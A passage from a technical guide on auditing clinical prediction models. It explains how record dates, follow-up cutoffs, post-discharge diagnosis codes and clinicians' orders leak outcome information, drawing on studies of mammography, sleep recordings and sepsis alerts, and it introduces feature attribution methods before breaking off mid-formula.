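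A model trained on item 211 receives no heart rates once the hospital stops using that code, so the drop is not evidence that the model relied on the date. A model may learn to rely on the date when developers train it on patients from both periods, because the codes then identify each patient's period.

Few researchers would notice if record dates predicted the outcome. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) reviewed the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found none that took time into account in its tests. They suggest that one reason is that public datasets commonly have their timestamps removed. An auditor should ask the data's owner for at least the year of each record, but keep the year out of the model's input.

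### Why a recent patient can only be a case

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, describe what happens when a network can infer the date and the study has a fixed end. They call the fault administrative-cutoff leakage. (Leakage means that the data contain information about the outcome that would be missing when the model is used.)

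Let D be the date of a patient's record and τ the date on which the study stops collecting outcomes. The longest follow-up the patient can have is

A = τ − D

Suppose the model predicts whether an event will happen within n years. A patient counts as a case as soon as the event occurs during follow-up, but counts as event-free only after n years of follow-up without the event, which requires A to be at least n.

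Ruth and Maria are hypothetical women with the same risk of breast cancer, in a study that ends on 1 January 2026 and measures cancer within five years. Ruth had her mammogram on 1 January 2018, so A is 8 years. Maria had hers on 1 January 2024, so A is 2 years.

| What happens after the mammogram | Ruth (A = 8) | Maria (A = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer after one year | Case | Case |
| Cancer after four years | Case | Unknown |
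| No cancer for five years | Event-free | Unknown |

An ordinary five-year test leaves out patients whose outcome is unknown. Maria therefore enters the test as a case or not at all.

Now suppose there are 1,000 women like Ruth and 1,000 like Maria, and that 10 women in each group develop cancer every year. The 2018 group supplies 50 cases and 950 event-free women. The 2024 group supplies 20 cases, and its other 980 women drop out of the analysis. We can test how well the date alone predicts cancer by scoring each woman by the year of her mammogram, with later years counting as higher risk. The 20 recent cases rank above all the event-free women, and the 50 older cases tie with them. The AUROC is 20/70 + ½ × 50/70, or 0.64, although the yearly risk is the same in both groups.

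If a network were trained on the same labels, all 20 of its mammograms from 2024 would come from women with cancer. It could lower its training error by giving a high score to any image that looks like it was taken in 2024.

Medical records often make the imbalance worse. A diagnosis enters the record when it happens, but a hospital usually learns that a woman is still free of cancer only when she comes back. If Maria's next screening falls after the study ends, she may have no documented cancer-free time at all, even though two years have passed. Xu and colleagues call this asymmetric censoring. (Censoring is the statistician's word for follow-up that stops before the event.)

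### Measuring the problem

Xu and colleagues propose diagnostics that an auditor can run in order. All but the last can be run without the clinical model, and the last requires only the model's scores.

1. **Train a date probe.** Train a separate model to predict D from the input and test it on other patients. Repeat with the dates shuffled. If the probe does clearly better with the real dates, the date is recoverable.
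2. **Count the records too close to the end.** For each prediction period n, calculate ρ(n) = (number of records with D > τ − n) / (number of records). In the example above, ρ(5) is 0.5. Any value above zero means that some patients can be cases but cannot be confirmed as event-free.
3. **Calculate the AUROC of the date alone.** This is AUROC_n(D) = P(D_i > D_j), where i is a random patient with the event within n years and j is a random patient known to be event-free beyond n years. Ties count as half.
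4. **Calculate the outcome-conditional date concordance (OCDC).** Take all pairs of patients with the same event status, almost the same observed time and different dates. OCDC_n is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the later patient the higher n-year risk, again counting ties as half. A model that does not use the date should score about 0.5.

For OCDC, one pair might be two women both diagnosed about 18 months after their mammograms, one taken in 2018 and the other in 2024. Their outcomes give no reason to expect a higher score for the 2024 mammogram. If the later mammogram gets the higher score in 80% of such pairs, the scores follow the date or something that changed along with it.

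The researchers tried the diagnostics on 10,000 simulated patients with record dates from 2018 to 2025 and follow-up to 2026. The inputs contained information about the date but not about risk, so an AUROC that reflected only risk prediction would be 0.5. For five-year predictions, 57% of the records were too close to the end of follow-up to cover the full period. When the inputs revealed the date clearly, the date alone reached an AUROC of 0.745, and a model with a separate output for each prediction period reached 0.740, with an OCDC of 0.876.

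Harrell's C-index, another common measure, stayed at 0.505. It is the share of patient pairs that the model orders correctly, counting every pair in which one patient is known to have had the event first. If Ruth develops cancer after one year, she can be compared with Maria, who was still under observation and healthy at that point. Recent patients therefore appear on the healthy side of some comparisons, but this protects the C-index only to a limited extent. When the researchers made the documentation of healthy patients asymmetric, the C-index rose to 0.610 and the five-year AUROC to 0.821, so a C-index well above chance does not rule out the fault.

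### Twenty-five thousand mammograms

For a test on real patients, Xu and colleagues used 25,511 screening mammograms taken from 8,702 women between January 2013 and August 2020. They identified cancers from pathology records and used later screening visits to confirm which women were cancer-free.

In the original data, outcomes stopped in August 2020, the same month as the last mammograms. The later exams had a median of 1.3 years of documented follow-up, compared with 4.5 years for the earlier ones. The researchers then collected outcomes up to August 2025, which raised the overall median to 5.9 years, and kept the images and their dates the same. They trained one network on each version of the outcomes, with the same design and settings, using 70% of the women for training and the rest for testing. Neither network received the date as an input. A separate date probe reached an AUROC of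 0.83, so the images contained information about roughly when they were taken.

Each cell below gives the result with the original follow-up, then with the longer follow-up.

| Years ahead | Share too close to the end | AUROC, date alone | AUROC, network | OCDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39, 0.00 | 0.75, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.56, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.52 | 0.78, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.49 |
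| 4 | 0.73, 0.00 | 0.91, 0.53 | 0.84, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.86, 0.07 | 0.96, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.49 |

With the original follow-up, the network seemed to predict cancer better further into the future. This is suspicious even without the other columns, because distant events are usually harder to predict. With longer follow-up, the AUROC was 0.68 for every prediction interval. The network's C-index changed much less, from 0.70 to 0.67, even though the C-index of the date alone fell from 0.71 to 0.50.

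The OCDC never exceeded 0.58, even where the five-year AUROC was 0.18 higher than the AUROC with longer follow-up. Auditors should therefore not assume that a value slightly above 0.5 is harmless.

The experiment does not show how much of that 0.18 came from what the network had learned. Each network was trained and tested on its own version of the outcomes, so the change in test labels could also have moved the score. Testing the first network on the outcomes from the longer follow-up would separate the two effects. Either way, 0.86 was a bad estimate of how well the network could pick out women who would develop cancer.

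### Ranking sleep studies by date

Competition labels can have the same fault. PhysioNet, which hosts medical research data, runs a yearly contest, and in 2026 it asked teams to predict cognitive impairment from an overnight sleep recording. *Fusion of Age-Residualized Engineered Sleep Features with Raw EEG*, by Cha, Choi and Cho, describes the labeling rules. A positive patient had at least two qualifying diagnoses, the first of them one to six years after the recording. A negative patient had no such diagnosis and at least six years of later clinical visits. Someone recorded four years before the data ended could therefore be labeled positive but not negative, since they couldn't have six years of later visits. Of the 6,600 training patients, 498 were positive.

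The organisers did guard against a different shortcut, the patient's age. In the contest's unofficial first phase, Nejedly, Jurak and Plesinger ranked first among 246 submissions, with an AUROC of 0.817, by dividing each patient's age by 100 and ignoring the recording (*The Age is a Strong Baseline*). The age-conditioned AUROC described in PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies* compares a positive patient only with negative patients within two years of the same age. This removes most of the benefit of knowing the age, but a model can still benefit fully from knowing the record date.

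In *Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset*, Williams ranked the patients in each hospital by recording date, treating later recordings as higher risk, without any training. On patients from a hospital that the teams could not see, the date alone had an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.752 for the best official entry. PhysioNet had shifted each patient's dates by up to a year in either direction to protect privacy, which blurs the order of the recordings but cannot hide a gap of several years. In an analysis that removed the timing that came from the follow-up rule, the date's AUROC fell from 0.690 to 0.527, so nearly all of its advantage over chance came from the rule.

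Equal scores do not establish that the leading entries had learned the date, but at least one entry was built to use it. Yuxuan Xu's *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography* describes a program that, if time allowed, combined its sleep measurements with the time the database created each record. The entry scored 0.748, but the organisers did not return the fitted model, so nobody outside the organising team knows whether the run reached that step. The paper recommends a separate test with the creation time removed before anyone uses the model at a new site.

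Cha and colleagues' model scored 0.736 without a date among its inputs. It may have detected real signs of decline in the sleep recordings, or it may have inferred the recording period from differences in equipment. Williams also trained networks on the raw signals. Those networks scored 0.683 to 0.701 across the training hospitals but only 0.501 to 0.556 at the hidden hospital, so what they learned did not carry over.

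### Healthy in 2012, sick in 2015

Dates can also predict the outcome when a team collects data from healthy and sick patients in different years. Longer follow-up would not fix this. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, found an extreme case in a public set of thermal breast images. Their five networks separated normal from sick patients with AUROCs of 0.940 to 0.990. These are surprisingly high for thermography, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers ineffective as a standalone screening test.

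The file names contained the dates. In the test set of 53 images, every image from 2012 and 13 of the 15 from 2013 were normal, while every image from 2015 onwards was sick. The year alone predicted the diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.974. The networks' scores correlated about as strongly with the year (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.83) as with the diagnosis (0.75 to 0.84). Normal and sick examples differed visibly in framing and posture.

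The next step is to compare patients from the same years, but only two years contained both groups, which left 14 normal and 7 sick images. Even within those two years, the year alone scored 0.821. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues concluded that the disease cannot be separated from the date in these data. On a second set of thermal images, which one study had collected under a common protocol, the same kinds of network scored between 0.504 and 0.637. These scores fit the suspicion about the first set, but the second task was harder (benign against malignant) and had only 24 test patients.

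### When the risk really has changed

Sometimes later patients do have a higher recorded risk, because the disease has become more common or screening has improved. The date-only AUROC and OCDC then also rise, so neither measure shows why record dates predict the outcome.

Comparing event rates over a period that every patient has completed can show whether the risk itself changed. In the invented study, everyone has two years of follow-up, and 2% of the women in each group develop cancer within that time. The risk has not changed, so the date's five-year AUROC of 0.64 must come from the cutoff. If the two-year rate had doubled between 2018 and 2024, part of the 0.64 would reflect a real increase in risk. The comparison is reliable only if diagnoses are recorded equally completely in both years.

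Both causes can operate together. In one simulation, Xu and colleagues made the risk rise over the years and kept the cutoff. A survival network, which predicts when an event will happen and can use incomplete follow-up, had a five-year AUROC of 0.814. This fell to 0.581 with longer follow-up, so most of the apparent performance came from the cutoff rather than the real trend in risk.

Even a real trend is of little use for ranking patients in a clinic. Everyone who has a mammogram this week has it in the same week, so the date cannot distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. It can only help calibrate the average predicted risk. An auditor should therefore calculate the AUROC within each year, just as Zech and colleagues did within each hospital. Zhou and colleagues go further and imitate real use by training a model on the data available up to a given year and testing it separately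 on each later year. The years closest to the cutoff still need care because they may have no confirmed event-free patients.

### Why reweighting fails and longer follow-up works

Inverse probability of censoring weighting is a standard correction for incomplete follow-up. It gives each patient with a known outcome a weight of 1 divided by the probability of remaining under observation long enough for that outcome to be known. If half of all patients drop out at two years, each patient whose outcome becomes known later counts twice, for herself and for a similar patient who dropped out. Analysts usually estimate the probability from one curve for all patients. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) points out that this can give biased results if censoring is not independent of the event.

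In the invented study, half of the women who are still cancer-free at two years drop out at that point. The 950 event-free women from 2018 and the 30 women from 2018 who develop cancer after the second year therefore get a weight of 2. The 40 earlier cases, 20 from each group, keep a weight of 1. The weighted cases add up to 80 from 2018 and 20 from 2024, so the AUROC of the date is 20/100 + ½ × 80/100, or 0.60. The correction moves it only slightly from 0.64 towards 0.5, because every event-free woman in the test still has a mammogram from 2018, and weighting these women more heavily cannot show what a healthy woman's mammogram from 2024 looks like.

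A more flexible method, which estimates a separate probability for each patient from her inputs, can make matters worse. If the inputs reveal the date, the probability that Maria remains under observation for five years is zero, so her weight, 1 divided by that probability, is undefined. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, worked out what this does to the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. As the estimated probabilities approach the true zeros and ones, patients like Maria contribute to the score only if they have the event. The best possible score then goes to a model that predicts the true risk for patients with enough follow-up and a probability of 1 for everyone else. A model can therefore improve its score by using the shortcut that the auditor wants to detect.

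Longer follow-up supplies the missing patients. If the invented study continued to 1 January 2029, Maria's A would be 5 years. Her group would then have 50 cases and 950 event-free women, the same as Ruth's, and the date's AUROC would be 0.5. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues where the cutoff was the only problem, reweighting lowered the survival network's five-year AUROC from 0.733 to 0.704, while longer follow-up lowered it to 0.497.

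The condition to aim for is

τ − (latest D) ≥ n

A developer who cannot wait for full follow-up can predict over a shorter period or leave out the recent records. The records left out have to include those of recent patients who had the outcome. If Maria's 20 cases stay in the test, it will still have the same fault. Kvamme and Borgan propose a version of the Brier score that follows this rule by scoring only patients whose potential follow-up reaches the chosen time, whatever happened to them.

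Leaving out recent records removes the patients who most resemble those the model will be used on next, and it may not be enough. In the simulation with asymmetric documentation, it lowered the AUROC of the date alone only from 0.806 to 0.630. The remaining patients all had enough potential follow-up, but the later ones still had less documented time without the event. Longer follow-up lowered the AUROC to 0.513. After any such repair, the auditor should recalculate the AUROC of the date alone.

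## Checking whether inputs already contain the outcome or the clinician's judgement

A fixed follow-up window leaks the outcome through the choice of patients. An outcome can also leak through a single input, such as a diagnosis that staff enter after the patient has died. An auditor can find most leakage of this kind by checking when each input became available. It is harder to deal with an input that was available before the prediction but exists only because a doctor already suspected the disease.

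### Rebuilding the record as it stood

The auditor needs to know when someone recorded each input, when it became visible in the record and what prompted it. Data extracts often keep only one time per entry, which may not be the one the auditor needs. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists five times for a single laboratory test: the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the final result.

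Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 06:00. The entries below are invented.

| Input | Time in the extract | Visible from | What prompted it | In the 06:00 record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 05:45 | 05:46 | Routine check | Yes |
| Creatinine result | 05:30 (sample) | 06:40 | Routine morning test | No |
| Blood culture order | 02:10 | 02:10 | Suspected infection | Yes |
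| Positive blood culture | 02:30 (sample) | 09:00 next day | Suspected infection | No |
| Sepsis diagnosis code | Admission date | Six days after discharge | Billing | No |

The rebuilt record keeps only entries that were visible by the prediction time. It should also contain the values as they stood at that time, because staff correct entries later and some extracts keep only the time of the last change.

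The outcome needs a different timestamp. Albu and colleagues recommend the time that best matches the patient's condition, which for a blood test is when the nurse took the sample. If the creatinine result in the table revealed kidney injury and the auditor dated the injury to 06:40, a prediction made at 06:00 would seem 40 minutes early, although the blood drawn at 05:30 already showed the injury.

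The choice of patients can leak information too. A developer who selects "heart patients" by their discharge codes tests the model on a group that nobody could have identified at admission.

The auditor then runs the model on the rebuilt records and compares the AUROC with the developer's figure. If the hospital can run the model silently, calculating live scores without showing them to staff, the inputs cannot include entries made after each score is calculated.

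The hardest thing to establish is why an entry was made, because the reason is seldom recorded. Ward protocols and checks of how often other patients have the same test at the same hour both help. The blood culture order in the table passes every timing check, but the model can still use it as a sign that a doctor suspects an infection.

### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

Hospitals describe each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, mainly for billing. In MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston hospital database, trained coders assign these codes after discharge, once they have reviewed the signed notes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only these codes to predict death in hospital across 422,534 admissions, 8,417 of which ended in death. Three standard types of model reached AUROCs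 of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used much of the rest of the record.

The strongest codes in the logistic regression explain why. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. Doctors already know that a brain-dead patient will die. A patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain may have appendicitis, go into septic shock and die after a cardiac arrest, but on the first day only the abdominal pain is in the record.

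Ramadan and colleagues also examined 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the current admission. In 37 of them, the inputs included diagnosis codes from that admission, even though, according to the database's documentation, those codes are assigned after discharge.

The AUROC of 0.97 does not measure how much those 37 studies overstated their results. The experiment did not separate codes that describe the patient's death from codes for diabetes or high blood pressure, which staff usually know about from the start. An auditor can measure the overstatement in a particular model by removing the current stay's codes, retraining the model and comparing the results.

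Codes flagged as present on admission can still reveal diagnoses made later, so keeping only those codes does not solve the problem. Coders assign the flag after they assign the code, and a condition can be present before anyone knows about it, as the appendicitis in the example was. Codes from earlier stays are safer, as long as disputes with insurers have not changed them since. Free-text notes need the same check on timing, since a discharge summary may state the outcome.

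A code for superficial injury of the cornea was the 17th most important input in one of the study's models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that it signalled a low risk of death, because clinicians who take the time to record such a minor injury probably have a stable patient. If so, the model was partly relying on what clinicians chose to document, as well as on the injury itself.

### Predicting from orders without results

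Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call a record entry clinician-initiated if it exists because of a clinician's decision. A troponin test, which detects heart damage, is clinician-initiated if a doctor chose to order it, but its result is not. The decision alone can be very informative. The paper cites earlier work in which patients whose white blood cell count was normal but was tested at an unusual hour had lower three-year survival than patients with abnormal counts.

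Researchers trained networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals to see how well they could predict outcomes from demographic details, basic facts about the admission and the list of charges from the first calendar day. The charges showed which tests and drugs the hospital had provided, but the data contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The comparison figures come from networks that other researchers had trained on full records.

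| Outcome | AUROC, charges and admission details | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charge-based networks performed almost as well as the full-record networks, despite having less data. For a patient admitted at 23:30, the charge-based networks had half an hour of data, while the full-record networks had 24 hours.

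This result shows that a high AUROC is weak evidence that a model has detected anything beyond what the doctors already suspected. It does not prove that the full-record networks relied on doctors' decisions, because two models can score about the same by using different information, and these two sets of results came from different hospitals. A charge also gives information about the patient's condition, since a patient who receives a strong diuretic may well have heart failure. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose their figures as a minimum that a model should exceed before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients. The largest Comet model scored 0.770 for readmission, which exceeds that minimum, although on different patients.

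A model that relies on doctors' orders can also give wrong advice. Suppose a doctor orders a scan to rule out a dangerous clot and the scan is clear. The doctor stops worrying, but the model may keep the patient's risk score high because the scan was ordered.

### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

To test whether a sepsis alarm goes off before doctors suspect the disease, researchers need to know when the suspicion began. Nobody records that moment, so researchers use a recognition proxy, a recorded event that stands in for it, such as the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

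Researchers have applied this test to both versions of Epic's sepsis model: the original, a penalised logistic regression, and the update, a large set of decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but the test works for any model because it needs only the model's scores and the times of the orders. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the original. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays.

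Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The original model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met those criteria. When they counted only scores from before the first such order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

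*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the update, using 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The proxy was the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| Model and site | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 0.62 | 0.47 |
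| Update, Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Update, Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Update, Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Update, MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The update kept nearly all of its ability to rank patients when the researchers moved the deadline earlier, to the first order. This is good evidence that its performance does not depend mainly on those three kinds of order. It may still rely on other actions by clinicians, because its inputs include diagnoses, procedures and the drugs patients receive, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). A worried nurse may also check a patient more often, or a doctor may request a scan, before anyone orders a culture.

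The two rows for Michigan do not isolate the effect of the new software either, because the studies used different years, definitions of sepsis and proxies. In the 2026 study, the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the criteria, so part of the contrast with 0.62 comes from the setting. However, the updated model performed better than the original at all four sites when both were tested on the same patients, including before the first order.

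Some features of the 2026 study may make both models look more accurate than they are. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed is counted as not having it. The alerts were also live, so an alert may come before the proxy because it prompted a doctor to order a culture. Wong and colleagues point out that the sites had used the original model's alerts beforehand and that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change, which makes a large distortion less likely.

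How researchers combine a patient's scores matters even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the update without local tuning while it ran silently in three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the maximum score from each stay, but averaged 0.62 when they tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The lower figure is closer to what a ward that receives alerts hour by hour will experience.

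### Why truncation does not measure the doctors' contribution

The original model's fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 does not simply measure the part of its performance that came from doctors. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple comparison model built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders among its inputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop more than half as large as the original model's.

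Truncating the data at the first order removes the orders but also changes the prediction task. The remaining scores come from earlier in the stay, when the patient may be less ill and the record contains less. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on file at the first treatment indicator, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Truncation also changes the mix of patients, since those whom doctors treat on arrival contribute few scores or none.

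The use of maximum scores adds a purely arithmetical effect. Suppose a model produces random numbers, and the auditor takes the highest of m scores for a patient with sepsis and the highest of n scores for a patient without it. The overall highest score is equally likely to be any of the m + n, so

AUROC = m / (m + n)

When both patients have 12 scores, the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be for a useless model. If truncation leaves the sepsis patient with 6 scores and the other patient with 12, the AUROC falls to 0.33, although the model has not changed. The effect is smaller in practice because real scores from one patient resemble each other, but it may help explain how an AUROC can fall below chance. The same effect inflates the AUROC when the sepsis patients have more scores than the others.

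Truncation can also leave some of the doctors' contribution in the data. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A proxy can also be late. If a doctor becomes worried at midnight, asks for hourly blood pressure readings and orders a culture at 2 a.m., the truncated data still include those two hours of readings.

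The drop was 0.15 for Epic's model and 0.09 for the comparison model, which suggests that Epic's model was more sensitive to the timing of treatment. The 0.06 difference does not measure how much doctors' judgement contributed, though. Removing the orders while keeping the patients and prediction times fixed makes a cleaner comparison. It still cannot show why the orders were placed, because a lactate order that a protocol triggers automatically at a certain temperature looks the same in the data as one from a worried doctor.

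### Asthma as a sign of low risk

Clinicians' decisions can also enter a model through the outcome. In the best-known case, from the 1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

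Doctors on the project could explain the rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with both conditions usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, but they decided against using the network on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues made the story famous in 2015 with *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained a model that lets people plot and edit the effect of each input, and it also linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

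No check on timing would have caught this, because the patient's asthma was in the record before admission. Asthma is also a fact about the patient rather than a doctor's decision. The low predicted risk was correct for patients who would get intensive care, and it became dangerous only if someone used it to decide who could go without that care.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding when a model may use clinicians' actions. The framework starts from what the developer claims the model can do.

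| Claim | May the model use clinicians' actions? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks patients whom doctors are already investigating | Yes | Performance at that stage, on rebuilt records |
| Predicts the outcome before anyone suspects it | Only actions that would already have happened by then | Performance before a recognition proxy, repeated with earlier and later proxies |
| Detects a change in the patient before staff do | As above | Also an independent judgement of when the change became recognisable |

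By this standard, a model that forecasts demand for intensive care beds may use orders as inputs, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest similar uses in planning and staffing. The second claim does not hold for the original Epic model at Michigan. The updated model has reasonable support for that claim at four health systems, with the reservations above, but no evidence yet for the third claim.

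Yang and colleagues show with a small constructed example why a good AUROC and early alerts cannot settle the matter. Imagine a doctor who is always right about which patients will develop sepsis and orders a test for exactly those patients at 02:00. A model that simply repeats the order raises an alert at 03:00, and the patients meet the sepsis criteria at 09:00. The model has an AUROC of 1 and a six-hour lead, and all of its inputs were available in time. But its alert comes an hour after the doctor's order. The apparent lead is the sum of two intervals:

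(criteria − alert) = (order − alert) + (criteria − order)

In this example, 6 = −1 + 7. Developers usually report the total (6), but a ward that wants an early warning needs to know the first term (−1).

A model that relies on test orders also depends on the judgement of the doctors who placed them. In another of their constructed examples, half of the patients have the condition. One group of doctors orders the test correctly for 90% of patients and another for 60%. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from both groups predicts a probability of 0.75 whenever a test is ordered. The true probability is 0.90 if the order came from the first group and 0.60 if it came from the second. The model is therefore less accurate for patients of the second group, whose doctors need more help.

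The framework is based on argument, not patient data, and its third claim would take a lot of work to check. Reviewers would have to read each record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened next, and mark when the patient first departed from the expected course. For a patient recovering from pancreatic surgery, they might see only what was available by 06:00 on the third day. If they see no departure at 06:00 but do at noon, it became recognisable between those times, and an alert at 09:00 could have come before or after it. The doctors' judgement would still have some influence on even careful reviewers, because some measurements were taken only because someone on the ward was already worried.

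## Attributing a prediction to its inputs

Checks on the data show which spurious features a network could use. The auditor then has to find out which ones it does use. Most audits begin with attribution, which is calculating how much each input contributed to a prediction. Different attribution methods can give different results for the same patient, even when applied correctly, because they measure contribution differently.

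Suppose a network's estimate of a patient's risk follows this formula:

f = 0.1 + 0.2L + 0.5M + 0.1LM

L is 1 if the scan shows a lesion, M is 1 if it carries a hospital's mark, and each is 0 otherwise. The predicted risk is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the lesion alone, 0.6 with the mark alone and 0.9 with both. An auditor never has such a formula for a real network, but here we can use it to check each method. We want to explain the prediction for a patient whose scan has both the lesion and the mark.

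### Small changes and deletions

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For this patient, the gradient is 0.2 + 0.1M = 0.3 for the lesion and 0.5 + 0.1L = 0.6 for the mark. Software can calculate the gradients for every pixel of a scan in a single backward pass through the network, so this is one of the fastest methods.

A gradient can miss an important input when the network's output is flat around the patient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Clinical networks usually have a mild form of this problem because their last step converts a score into a probability p, with a slope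 of p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and only about 0.01 at a risk of 99%, so gradients shrink for the patients at highest risk.

In occlusion, the auditor hides one input entirely instead of changing it slightly, then runs the network again and records the drop in predicted risk. Hiding only the lesion lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.6, and hiding only the mark lowers it to 0.3. On a scan, the auditor slides a grey square across the image and repeats the calculation at each position. The training scans probably had no grey squares, so part of the change may come from the square itself.

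The two drops add up to 0.9, but the lesion and the mark together raised the risk by only 0.8. Each deletion also removes the extra 0.1 that appears when both are present, so occlusion counts it twice.

### Dividing the whole difference

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both compare the patient with a reference, an input that represents the absence of the features. They divide the difference between the two predicted risks among the features, and the shares add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness. If the reference patient has neither the lesion nor the mark, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

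Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the patient x and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i at (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. In the example, L and M both equal α along the line, so the lesion's gradient is 0.2 + 0.1α, which averages 0.25. The mark's gradient is 0.5 + 0.1α, which averages 0.55.

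A computer approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5% of the integral. The auditor can easily check this using completeness. Ten steps at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 give attributions of 0.255 and 0.555, which add up to 0.81 instead of 0.80, so the calculation needs more steps.

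Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. The inputs appear one at a time in some order, and each receives the change in risk that it causes on arrival. The Shapley value is the average over all orders. If the lesion appears first, it adds 0.2 and the mark then adds 0.6. If the mark appears first, it adds 0.5 and the lesion then adds 0.3. The averages are 0.25 for the lesion and 0.55 for the mark, the same as for integrated gradients. For n inputs, the formula is

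φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the risk when the network receives only the inputs in S. An exact calculation needs v for every possible set, over a million for 20 inputs, so SHAP software uses a sample of the sets. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sampled sets and 100 background cases to fill in the missing inputs, which could require 50,000 runs of the network to explain one prediction. For images, the paper hid groups of pixels together because there were too many sets of single pixels to sample well.

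Developers sometimes defend a method by saying that it is the only one with certain desirable properties, as Sundararajan and colleagues did for integrated gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims, and they prove four repaired versions. Such a proof shows that the method follows from its axioms, but it doesn't establish that the axioms fit an auditor's question.

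### LIME, Grad-CAM and attention

LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one patient. Software creates many altered copies z of the patient's input, for example by deleting words from a note, and runs the network on each. It then finds the weights b that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − b0 − b1·z1 − b2·z2 − …]² + penalty

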